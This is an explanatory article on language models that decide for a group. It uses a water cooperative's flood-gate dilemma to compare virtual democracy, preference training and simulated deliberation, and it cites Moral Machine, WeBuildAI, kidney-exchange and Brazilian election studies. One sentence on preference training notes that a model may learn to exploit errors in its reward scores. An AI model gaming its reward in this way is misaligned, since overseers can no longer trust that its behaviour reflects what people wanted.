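# Language models that act for a group: can a model trained on a community's stated values decide for it when time is short?

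## What it means for a model to decide for a group

A group model is a language model, or a system of several, that gives the answer or decision of a particular group. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from a very large body of text to continue the text they are given. The builders of a group model train it on the group's stated values or include those values with each question. Stated values are what members have said they want or care about in votes, ratings, interviews or written statements. People usually want a group model because some questions come up too often or too suddenly for the members to meet about each one. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, traces a related, older idea to César Hidalgo, who in 2018 proposed using software agents to let citizens take part in politics more often, and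 on more specific questions, than elections allow.

Suppose a water cooperative has 100 member households: 60 farms, 30 town homes and 10 fishing families. At 3 a.m. the river is rising, and the cooperative has twenty minutes to set its flood gate. If the gate stays shut, the river floods the fields and the low streets of the town. If it opens fully, the fields and streets stay dry, but the surge carries silt onto the oyster beds that the fishing families live off. If it opens halfway, the town stays dry, but the lowest fields flood and the fishing families lose part of their stock. Nobody can wake a hundred households and hold a meeting in twenty minutes, but the cooperative has a model trained on the members' answers to a questionnaire last year, and it can produce a gate position in seconds.

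### From last year's answers to a gate position

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, write a system of this sort as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the question, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n people, and Y is the output. For the cooperative, X is the river gauge and the clock, the hundred P's are last year's answers, and Y is a gate position. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, each P is much simpler than a full ranking of outcomes. It may be a sentence, or a handful of choices between pairs. Most of the work is using what a household wrote in the spring to infer how it would rank three gate positions in a flood, and the notation does not show this step.

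Problems can arise during elicitation, the process of getting people to express their values. The questionnaire may have gone out in the fortnight when the fishing families were at sea, or it may have asked about irrigation fees and mentioned floods only once. Even a direct answer mixes a wish with a belief. A farmer who wrote "open the gate early" may have thought that oyster beds clear themselves in a month. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the way a screen displays options affects what people choose, and that preferences change with experience. A household that chose one of two options may also have disliked both.

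The next step is aggregation, which uses a rule to combine many people's preferences into one result. The farms alone are a majority, so counting households can lead to a different gate position than weighing the size of each loss, even with the same answers.

The trained model can then fail to reflect the members' answers in its decisions. In the extreme case, it ignores them and gives whatever a generic flood manual would recommend. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a system that ignores everyone passes the formal test of treating all members equally. One check they propose is to run the system without the members' input and compare the two outputs. If the members would prefer the output produced without their input, the input has made the result worse.

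A sound model can still produce a bad decision if the gauge sticks or if no one who answered the questionnaire considered a flood that coincides with a spring tide. Bachmann and colleagues also count choices that someone makes for the group well before any question arrives: whether to use an AI system for this at all, which data to collect, what the training should reward, and how good the results must be before the system is used. In the cooperative, a contractor may have made most of these choices without the members realizing there were choices to make.

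### How a model learns what members want

Training begins with pretraining. Developers show the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The resulting model does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

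Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis describes fine-tuning on people's stated values. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a pool of 67. Each training example described a participant by age, politics, education and place, and gave the choice that person had made. Every pair appeared twice, once in each order, because language models are sensitive to which option comes first. The fine-tuning updated only about 12 per cent of the model's parameters.

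To prompt a model with a profile, the builder writes a description of the group and places it before the question, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) made such profiles for thousands of Reddit forums, partly by having a language model condense each forum's fifty most popular posts into statements of shared values. The cooperative could do the same with its questionnaire, and could correct the profile tonight if it found a mistake. The drawback is that the model has to draw on its general training to fill in how farmers or oyster growers tend to think.

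In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared prompted and trained models on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. The models had to predict which comments were in their community's top 5 per cent by votes and which were in the bottom 70 per cent. The score is roughly the chance that a model ranks a comment from the top group above one from the bottom group, so guessing scores 0.5. The best prompted model reached 0.62. Small language models reached between 0.64 and 0.71 after fine-tuning, and a compact text classifier, trained separately for each community, reached 0.74. The comments date from 2016 and 2017 and the newest prompted model was GPT-5-mini, so the gap may well have changed since. Upvoting a comment also differs from deciding about a gate. Still, the result suggests that a description of a group is a poor substitute for training on many examples of what it approves,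 and a small group has few such examples. Lin and Wei found that accuracy was lower in forums with few subscribers, and a hundred households would be a very small forum.

Commercial chatbots also go through preference training, and many proposals for group models borrow its machinery. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. On these choices developers train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A high number, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it, means that the majority think the response good. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties scores to choices as follows, where r(A) is the score of answer A:

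P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, people are expected to choose each equally often. The larger the difference, the more often they are expected to choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. They also penalise it for moving far from its starting point, since it may otherwise learn to exploit errors in the scores.

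The formula has no term for who is choosing. It assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states explicitly. In the cooperative, the 90 farms and town homes choose "open the gate fully" over "keep it shut", and the 10 fishing families choose the opposite. The score difference that fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. One person who answered the question a hundred times and chose "open" ninety times would produce the same number, so the score can't distinguish ten families with a settled, opposing interest from one member who occasionally wavers. The score also doesn't measure how much each household stands to lose, though the fishing families could lose their living and some of the ninety would only have a wet afternoon.

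Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is not available to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off homes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American award for low-income students, so preference training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who needed the information lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, in the idealised case of unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank options exactly as a Borda count would. A Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, each beats the others, so pooling ratings is in effect an election. *Open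 Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the loss of rare but important preferences among the expected results.

A group model can take account of who gave each answer. Liu and colleagues survey reward models that take information about the rater as an input, so a fishing family's answers can be kept distinct from other people's. They think the harder problem is deciding whether to estimate an average over everyone, the view of a subgroup, or each person's own view.

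### Three standards of faithfulness

Gudiño-Rosero notes that one can check a personal agent against the preferences of the person it represents, whereas an agent for a group has to combine the preferences of members who differ. This makes it harder to define faithfulness, which is how close the model's decision is to the one the group itself would make or endorse. The term is used for at least three standards.

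One standard is the members' present answers, meaning what they would say if they were all asked when the decision is needed. This standard is the easiest to test. A researcher withholds some of the answers people have given, has the model predict them and counts how many it gets right. Gudiño-Rosero did this by training on half of the Brazilian participants and predicting the choices of the other half. But present answers reflect gaps in the members' knowledge, and even correct predictions of each member's answer need an aggregation rule to produce one decision.

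Another is considered judgement, the view a person holds after learning the facts and hearing other people's arguments. A farmer who would say "open it fully" on the telephone might settle for half after learning that the oyster beds need three years to recover and a flooded pasture needs one season. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, aimed for this kind of judgement in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), which proposed training language models on records of people deliberating. The measure closest to what he cared about was agreement with real mini-publics. These are small panels of citizens, usually chosen at random, who study and discuss a question before deciding. This measure was also the most expensive, since each test needs a real panel. A cheaper one has the participants rate how well the model represents their values and reasoning.

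There is no obvious point at which a judgement has been considered enough. A longer discussion or a different first speaker may lead to a different conclusion, and Leike observes that people's values tend to change as they become better educated. The extreme case is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had improved in other ways. Leike saw his proposal as a step in that direction, but it stops well short because the builders are to record people's values again when they change their minds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also objects that deliberation is one aspect of democracy and an incomplete model of the whole.

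The remaining standard is later acceptance, meaning what the members would accept once they know what the model did and why. It is the closest to how people treat a human deputy who had to act alone. It is also the loosest, because members may accept several different gate positions, including one that none of them would have chosen. Hindsight distorts it too, since a reckless decision looks fine if the river crests lower than forecast. Acceptance can also depend on things other than the outcome, such as whether anyone tried to phone the fishing families first.

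The standards can lead to different decisions on the same night. The members' present answers might favour opening the gate fully, their considered judgement might favour opening it halfway, and they might afterwards accept either decision or neither. A figure for a model's faithfulness means little unless the reader knows which standard it uses.

### Advice, provisional decisions and binding decisions

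How faithful the model must be depends on how its answer is used. If the model only advises, it sends the night engineer a recommended gate position, and the gate stays where it is unless the engineer moves it. A provisional decision takes effect at once but remains open to challenge and reversal. A binding decision takes effect and counts as the members' decision under the cooperative's rules, so a farmer whose field floods has no more right to reopen it than after losing a vote.

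Leike's scheme is the provisional kind, meant to give preliminary answers to questions of value within minutes. He imagined a button in ChatGPT for disputing a response. Pressing it would start a simulated deliberation about whether the response was appropriate, and if the deliberation found that it wasn't, the case could go to a human reviewer. He wanted people to be involved in all important decisions.

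A disputed chatbot answer is easy to withdraw, but opening the gate for half an hour leaves silt on the oyster beds that a vote the next morning can't remove. For the fishing families, a provisional decision to open is therefore close to a binding one. Advice can also become nearly binding. An engineer alone at 3 a.m., with seventeen minutes left and no other evidence of what the members want, will probably do what the model recommends. Whether the model is in practice giving advice, making a provisional decision or making a binding one depends on what a person could still find out and undo in the time available, whatever the cooperative's rules call it.

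Proposals for group models take four broad approaches. In the first, called virtual democracy, the model predicts how each member would vote on the new question, and the predicted votes are counted. In the second, AI representatives, each speaking for one member, deliberate with one another, as in *Habermolt* (2026). In the third, the group agrees on written values in advance and the model follows them. In the fourth, the model only helps people decide; Lazar and Manuali, in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. The approaches differ on how accurately a model can predict members, whose view prevails when members disagree, whether stated values settle a case nobody discussed, when speed justifies the risk of misreading the group, and who is responsible for mistakes.

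## First view: predict each member's vote and count the predictions

Supporters of virtual democracy think a group can do most of its voting before a question arises. Members choose between options in imagined or past cases when they have time to think, and developers fit a model to each member's choices. When a real dilemma comes up, the system predicts how each member would vote and applies a voting rule to the predictions.

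*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) turns this view into a complete algorithm, with self-driving cars in mind. A car whose brakes fail may have to hit either a wall, killing its passengers, or someone crossing the street. Philosophers have argued about such choices for centuries without agreeing on principles that a programmer could write into the car. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that the car can instead combine many people's opinions on such dilemmas. They quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that the combined judgement may be morally better than any one person's, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The car would use the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid the accident and the law does not settle what to do.

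Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give three possible reasons to leave a moral decision to a machine. There may be no time to ask a person. Each decision may be too small to bother anyone with, although together the decisions matter a great deal. Or the moral choice may depend on a calculation that people cannot do. The first reason applies to the cooperative's flood gate. Researchers have also tried the approach on food donations, where the decisions are small and numerous, and on kidney exchange, where the calculation is very hard.

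### From pairwise choices to a gate position

The algorithm has four steps, and the first three take place before the emergency. The first step is data collection, in which each voter compares pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen. The designers describe every outcome by a list of numbers called features. The cooperative might use two features, each scored out of ten: how dry the land stays and how much of the oyster stock survives.

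The learning step fits a utility model to each voter's choices. The model gives the voter a weight for each feature, and the expected utility of an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. People do not answer consistently, so the model also adds a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution, whenever the voter considers an outcome. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. It gives the probability that a voter chooses outcome x over outcome z as

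P(x chosen over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

where β is the voter's list of weights, β · x is the expected utility of x, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. The formula does much the same job as the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula in preference training, except that every voter has separate weights. The algorithm picks the weights that make the voter's recorded choices as probable as possible.

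The summarisation step replaces all these sets of weights with their average. Noothigattu and colleagues included it for speed, since a car cannot run millions of models in a split second. Ideally the summary would reproduce the full spread of rankings that the separate models predict. They found no straightforward way to compute such a summary, so they looked for the weights whose utilities come closest to the average of the voters' utilities, and proved that the average of the voters' weights achieves this.

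When the dilemma arises, the machine scores each option with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score. The machine doesn't count anything, but a theorem about "swap-dominance" justifies calling this a vote. The summary model implies a distribution of rankings, as if a large electorate had voted. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, suppose halfway swap-dominates fully open as a gate position. If 30 per cent of this electorate ranks the positions halfway, fully open, shut, then at most 30 per cent can rank them fully open, halfway, shut. The same must hold for every other such pair of rankings.

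Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest expected utility swap-dominates all the others, so it wins or ties under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count meets these conditions, as do plurality voting (most first places wins) and many other common rules. The designer therefore does not have to choose between them, and the machine does not have to simulate an election. With the Borda count, the winner also stays the same if one of the losing gate positions turns out to be unavailable.

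Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, found similar agreement between voting rules under two weaker definitions of dominance. They suggest that a designer can cite the merits of all these rules to defend a decision. That defence depends on the summary representing the voters fairly.

### What averaging loses

The theorem applies to the imaginary electorate that the averaged weights imply, and the real voters may vote differently. For example, three households might vote on two gate positions. Position P, fully open, scores 9 for dry land and 2 for oysters. Position Q, halfway open, scores 5 for dry land and 7 for oysters.

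| | Weights (land, oysters) | P: fully open (9, 2) | Q: halfway (5, 7) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0.8, 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 | P |
| Town home | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | P |
| Fishing family | 0.1, 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 | Q |
| Averaged weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Q |

Two of the three households prefer P, so P would win a majority vote. But the averaged weights score Q above P, 6.0 to 5.5, and every voting rule the theorem covers would choose Q from the summary.

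Averaging the weights amounts to adding up the margins. The farm prefers P by 2.2 and the town home by 0.4, but the fishing family prefers Q by 4.1, which outweighs both combined. The average doesn't show how many households are on each side, or even that they disagree, because three households that all cared equally about land and oysters would produce the same average. Using the formula above, the separate models give a household picked at random about a 55 per cent chance of choosing P, while the summary gives about 31 per cent.

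Some people will think Q is the better decision anyway, since the fishing family has the most to lose. If so, the cooperative should openly adopt a rule that counts strength of preference, and it would need a better measure of strength than these weights. In the model, the random part of utility is the same size for everyone, so a household gets larger weights just for answering more consistently. A farmer who never contradicts himself moves the average more than one who sometimes does, even if the second farmer stands to lose more. Averaging also doesn't reliably protect minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and Heidari, 2023) showed that when two groups disagree over many cases, the smaller one gets its way less often than its share of the population would warrant.

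Averaging saves time with a million voters, but the cooperative does not need it. A computer can score three gate positions for a hundred households and count the results almost instantly. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) takes this approach, querying each model separately and applying a voting rule to the outputs.

### The test on 1.3 million people

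Noothigattu and colleagues tried the algorithm on data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the visitor chooses which of two groups the car should spare. The algorithm describes an outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 types of character, including pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The dataset held 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The researchers fitted weights for each person and averaged them across people.

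They then used 3,000 test dilemmas to check how often the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the separate models. They estimated the Borda count by sampling voters because the full comparison was too slow. The winners matched in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

So averaging did little harm here, but the three households show that this depends on the voters. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found that people's weights were fairly similar in the Moral Machine data and two other datasets, and that all the aggregation rules they tried performed about equally well. When they selected voters who disagreed more, the rules gave sharply different results. A cooperative of farmers and oyster growers is probably more like the selected voters than the website's visitors.

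The 98.2 per cent is also a comparison between models, so it does not measure how often the system chose what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to find out. Their simulations with invented voters give some idea of the error this leaves out. With ten features and 30 choices per voter, the fitted models led to the right winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time. With 100 choices per voter, the figure rose to 92.4 per cent. With 20 features and 30 choices, it was 74.6 per cent. The real visitors made about 14 choices each, and the model had 23 features.

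*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* treats the individual Moral Machine models as having low accuracy for this reason, and instead uses one model per country as the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to average out. They also point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. This made the predictions more accurate, but it does not help with choosing the features, which Noothigattu and colleagues concede is contentious because many people would say that a car should ignore gender and profession when deciding who lives.

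### Food donations in Pittsburgh

A small group can spend far more time on each member's model. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day, each of the charity's dispatchers had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. They often chose recipients for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

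Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building a system to recommend which organisations should receive a charity's donations. Their 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given features such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last delivery. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule that gave points for each feature. Fifteen people finished the process and compared the fitted model with their own rule without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

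Fourteen of the fifteen also answered 50 fresh questions. On average, the fitted models matched 83 per cent of these answers and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56 per cent for one volunteer to 94 per cent for a food pantry employee. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his handwritten rule, even though it matched 76 per cent of his answers and his fitted model matched 90 per cent. He believed that policy should come from principles, and he distrusted his own case-by-case answers. A staff member found that the paired questions made her think about travel time, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income, so the way she was asked affected which values her model contained. Several people felt they had answered the first few questions inconsistently.

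Lee and colleagues kept the models separate. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. All but one participant thought that different groups should have different voting power. On average they gave 46 per cent to the staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Because only three employees took part, each had about 15 per cent of the vote, while each of the six donors had less than 2 per cent. The system takes about five seconds to make its recommendations, and a dispatcher picks from the top twelve.

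The researchers replayed 1,760 past donations through the system and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality between recipients with the Gini index, which is 0 if all of them get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets everything. The index was 68 for the dispatchers and 42 for the system. The system also shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5 and sent food to somewhat poorer areas than the dispatchers did.

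The system did improve on the dispatchers' record, but this is weak evidence that it predicted the participants' votes correctly. The dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, so almost any method that considered the full list would have spread the food more evenly. Choosing recipients at random brought the Gini index down to 32. The tests of each person's model and the interviews are better evidence. In the interviews, participants said that taking part had made the system seem fairer to them. Almost all of them were glad that a dispatcher still made the final decision. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. The people who eat the food did not take part, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them.

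### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and the exchange must decide who gets a kidney and who keeps waiting.

Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people, recruited on the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk, which facts about a patient should matter. They kept the three most popular answers: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The 30-year-old who drank less and had no other major health problem won 94 per cent of comparisons,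 and the 70-year-old who drank more and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4 per cent.

The researchers pooled all 8,092 choices and fitted a single Bradley–Terry score to each type of patient. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then uses the scores only to choose between sets of transplants that reach that number. Participants had never compared, say, two favoured patients with three others, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores for such trade-offs.

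In simulations covering five years, the exchange found a match for about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores. But with the scores, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types already made them hard to match.

This is not strictly virtual democracy because, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, the method has no separate model of each participant and so involves no vote. They also object to treating the scores as a measure of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, the young patient's transplant is not necessarily worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues partly answered this objection with another simulation that kept the order of the scores but made the gaps between them tiny and equal. The results barely changed, so the order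 of the scores matters much more than their size for breaking ties. They still advise against using their weights in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients, donors and others in setting them.

### Language models as voters' agents

All these systems need someone to list the features in advance. If the flood threatens the road to the hospital and nobody listed road access as a feature, the cooperative's models have no weight for it. A language model is an attractive replacement for the list of weights because it can take a description of the new situation in ordinary words.

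Proposals to give every citizen a software agent came before today's chatbots. In Hidalgo's augmented democracy, citizens would no longer have to accept a party's whole bundle of policies, because their agents could assess each policy separately. Gudiño-Rosero contrasts this with attempts to build a single AI politician for everyone. One of these, the "AI Mayor" of Tama City near Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

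Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argued for similar agents, which he called voting avatars, as a remedy for low turnout. When Madrid let residents vote online about renovating one of its main squares, only 8 per cent of eligible voters did so. In Grandi's illustration, Sylvia votes in person on several questions each month, and her avatar learns from those votes, her emails and her conversations, and handles the rest. She finds that it has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, based on dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. They discuss it for five minutes, and her own view becomes clearer. The cooperative's model gets no such regular correction, because it depends on one questionnaire from last year. Grandi suggested starting with software that helps people form a view, and listed vote buying, data security and the legal status of the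 resulting decisions among the open problems.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested part of the idea by fine-tuning six language models on the Brazilian data introduced earlier. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Llama 2 7B correctly predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices made by people outside the training data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the next best, predicted 70.4 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis repeats the results without adding newer ones, so these figures describe only older models.

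The researchers compared each model with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose policies from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose from Bolsonaro's. They made the comparison for all four combinations of the participant's politics and the programme a policy came from, and the models were more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and Lula's policies, for example, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same programme. The models were right in 65 to 77 per cent of those cases, so their predictions reflected more than party loyalty.

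In this test the models had only each person's demographic profile, so two neighbours with the same profile would get the same prediction even if they disagreed. That falls well short of Sylvia's avatar. When the researchers also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of a person's own choices, its predictions improved the estimates of the whole sample's preferences more than predictions from profiles alone had.

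For these estimates, the researchers calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. They then checked how closely the win rates in a small random sample followed those among all 267 participants, using R², a measure that reaches 100 per cent when the two sets of rates match perfectly. A sample of 5 per cent, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30 per cent. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised it to about 75 per cent. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points. The method is therefore most useful to a group that has heard from few of its members. The cooperative has heard from every household, but none has been able to answer about tonight's flood.

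The gains for the whole sample were possible because many individual errors cancelled out, as supporters of virtual democracy expect. Errors cancel only if they fall about equally on both sides. All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than everyone else. Some models also changed their answers when the two policies swapped places, and in some cases they were consistent less than 70 per cent of the time. Gudiño and colleagues did not consider language models ready for full use in such a system.

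When predicted votes are counted, the direction of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose 55 of the cooperative's 100 households would vote to open the gate halfway and 45 to open it fully. A model that is wrong about ten households is 90 per cent accurate. If it is wrong about five on each side, the errors cancel out and it still predicts 55 to 45 for halfway. If all ten are households that would vote for halfway, it predicts 55 to 45 for fully open, and the gate opens fully.

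*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for online platforms such as Polis, where thousands of people vote on one another's opinions. Nobody can read every opinion, so platforms increasingly use models to fill in the missing votes. In the paper's experiments, models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of agreement, conflict and minority support. Before trusting a model with the gate, the cooperative would need to compare the model's predicted totals with real ones separately for the farms, the town homes and the fishing families.

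## Second view: let AI representatives deliberate for the members

If the cooperative's members could meet tonight, they would talk before they voted. An oyster grower might point out that silt does most of its damage at slack water, an hour from now. A farmer might offer to let the low pasture flood for that hour if the cooperative pays for reseeding. The meeting could then adopt a plan outside the three gate positions, and some members would change their minds. Virtual democracy leaves out this discussion because it uses members' existing views to predict their votes on a fixed list of options.

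Supporters of AI representatives think that a decision belongs to the group partly because the members discussed it, so a model should reproduce the discussion as well as the vote. They draw on deliberative democracy, a tradition in political theory closely associated with Jürgen Habermas, which holds that a collective decision is legitimate when it results from reasoned discussion. In this view, discussion changes people's preferences as well as combining them. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, an announcement by a group of more than 30 researchers, also argues that AI representatives with a deep understanding of their constituents' core values could negotiate in real time, whereas polls are slow and shallow.

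Language models can already help people deliberate by drafting statements that combine thousands of opinions. But people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so this doesn't help when a group needs a decision at 3 a.m.

### Leike's simulated mini-public

In March 2023, Leike set out a plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, for simulating the whole discussion. In his industry, staff at companies such as OpenAI wrote the rules for what a chatbot may say, and they often disagreed about them because the questions depended on values. He feared that commercial incentives would settle these questions if nobody built a better process. Real mini-publics could answer only a few of them, because a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and he had millions of questions in mind. A mini-public could write general principles for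 a model, but it could not judge every training example against them.

The first step in the plan is to collect questions about values. Paid reviewers read chatbot conversations and flag those that touch on politically or culturally sensitive subjects, grey areas in the content rules, or default behaviour that people might dispute. They leave out mathematics and plain questions of fact.

Next, people from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while the developers record them. Each participant writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics and firm moral beliefs. Leike prefers this to demographic labels because people with the same demographics often disagree. An AI assistant prepares a briefing that is as neutral as possible and answers factual questions, so participants can concentrate on their values. They discuss the question, look for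 a compromise and explain how they decided.

The developers then fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant's contributions to the discussion, given that person's background. He preferred the comparison with real mini-publics because the usual training score mostly reflects word choice, which matters little here.

When a new question arrives, several copies of the model, each with a different background, deliberate on it, and an aggregation rule turns the result into an answer. The copies might talk until they compromise, or they might hold a ranked vote, though ordinary voting tends to override a minority with strong views. They might also use quadratic voting, in which each voter has a budget of credits and needs n² of them to cast n votes on one question. If 90 households each spend one credit on opening the gate and ten fishing families each spend 100 on keeping it shut, the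 families win by 100 votes to 90, because each family casts ten votes. This system encourages real people to trade votes on a black market, but developers can stop simulated voters from trading. The model would still have to estimate how many credits each family would spend.

Leike lists both advantages and drawbacks of the simulation. It is fast, and he estimated that at 2023 prices one dollar would pay for a deliberation that would take people tens of hours. Anyone could read the transcript, add a copy with their own background, or change the voting rule and rerun the deliberation. The copies could consider technical or confidential information that most people never see. Developers could also make the copies more willing to compromise than the people they imitate, although he accepts that this would make them less faithful to those people.

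This approach has several drawbacks. Most people would never take part, and the few whose discussions the developers recorded would have a large influence on the result. A bad aggregation rule could spoil the result of good deliberation. Even a democratic process can produce a foolish answer, as when an online poll to name a British research ship chose Boaty McBoatface. Language models also carry stereotypes from their training data. If something goes wrong, the developers can study the transcript and adjust the system, but there is nobody to blame because no person made the decision.

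He also thought it was technically hard to simulate people who learn about a subject and change their minds. Models have improved a great deal since early 2023, but this drawback matters more than the others for the second view, because if the copies only restate the opinions they began with, the discussion adds little to a predicted vote.

Leike describes his system as a cheap approximation of democratic institutions and says it should not replace them. He intends it for the many small decisions that no institution would reach. The flood gate decision doesn't fit this scheme well, because it is important but leaves no time for the members to take part.

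### When an agent counts as a faithful representative

One way to define a good AI representative is as a clone, which in any situation is as likely as the person it represents to make any given remark. Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this standard is too strict, because an agent can phrase things differently without affecting the decision, and also too weak, because small errors in each remark can build up over several rounds of discussion.

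Their own definition compares the outcomes of the decision procedure. Let ω be the outcome when the members take part themselves and ω̃ the outcome when agents replace some or all of them. The gap between the agents and the members is

gap = max L( E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω̃)] )

Q is the value of an outcome to each member, E is the average over many runs, and L measures the distance between the two sets of averages. The maximum covers all the procedures and valuations under consideration, so the agents must do well even in the worst case. A gap of zero means the members do equally well, on average, whether they attend or send their agents. It doesn't require the two outcomes to be identical or the agents to sound like the members.

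Oddly, the definition counts any agent as faithful when its member can't affect the outcome. Suppose the cooperative decides by majority vote, and 90 households want to open the gate. The gate opens however a single fishing family's agent votes, so under that procedure the agent counts as faithful even if it votes with the farmers. Considering several procedures solves this problem only if at least one of them gives the family some influence.

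Jarrett and colleagues tested their approach on records of an earlier experiment in the United Kingdom. In that experiment, people in groups of three to five each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants wrote critiques, and the model revised the statement. The participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques.

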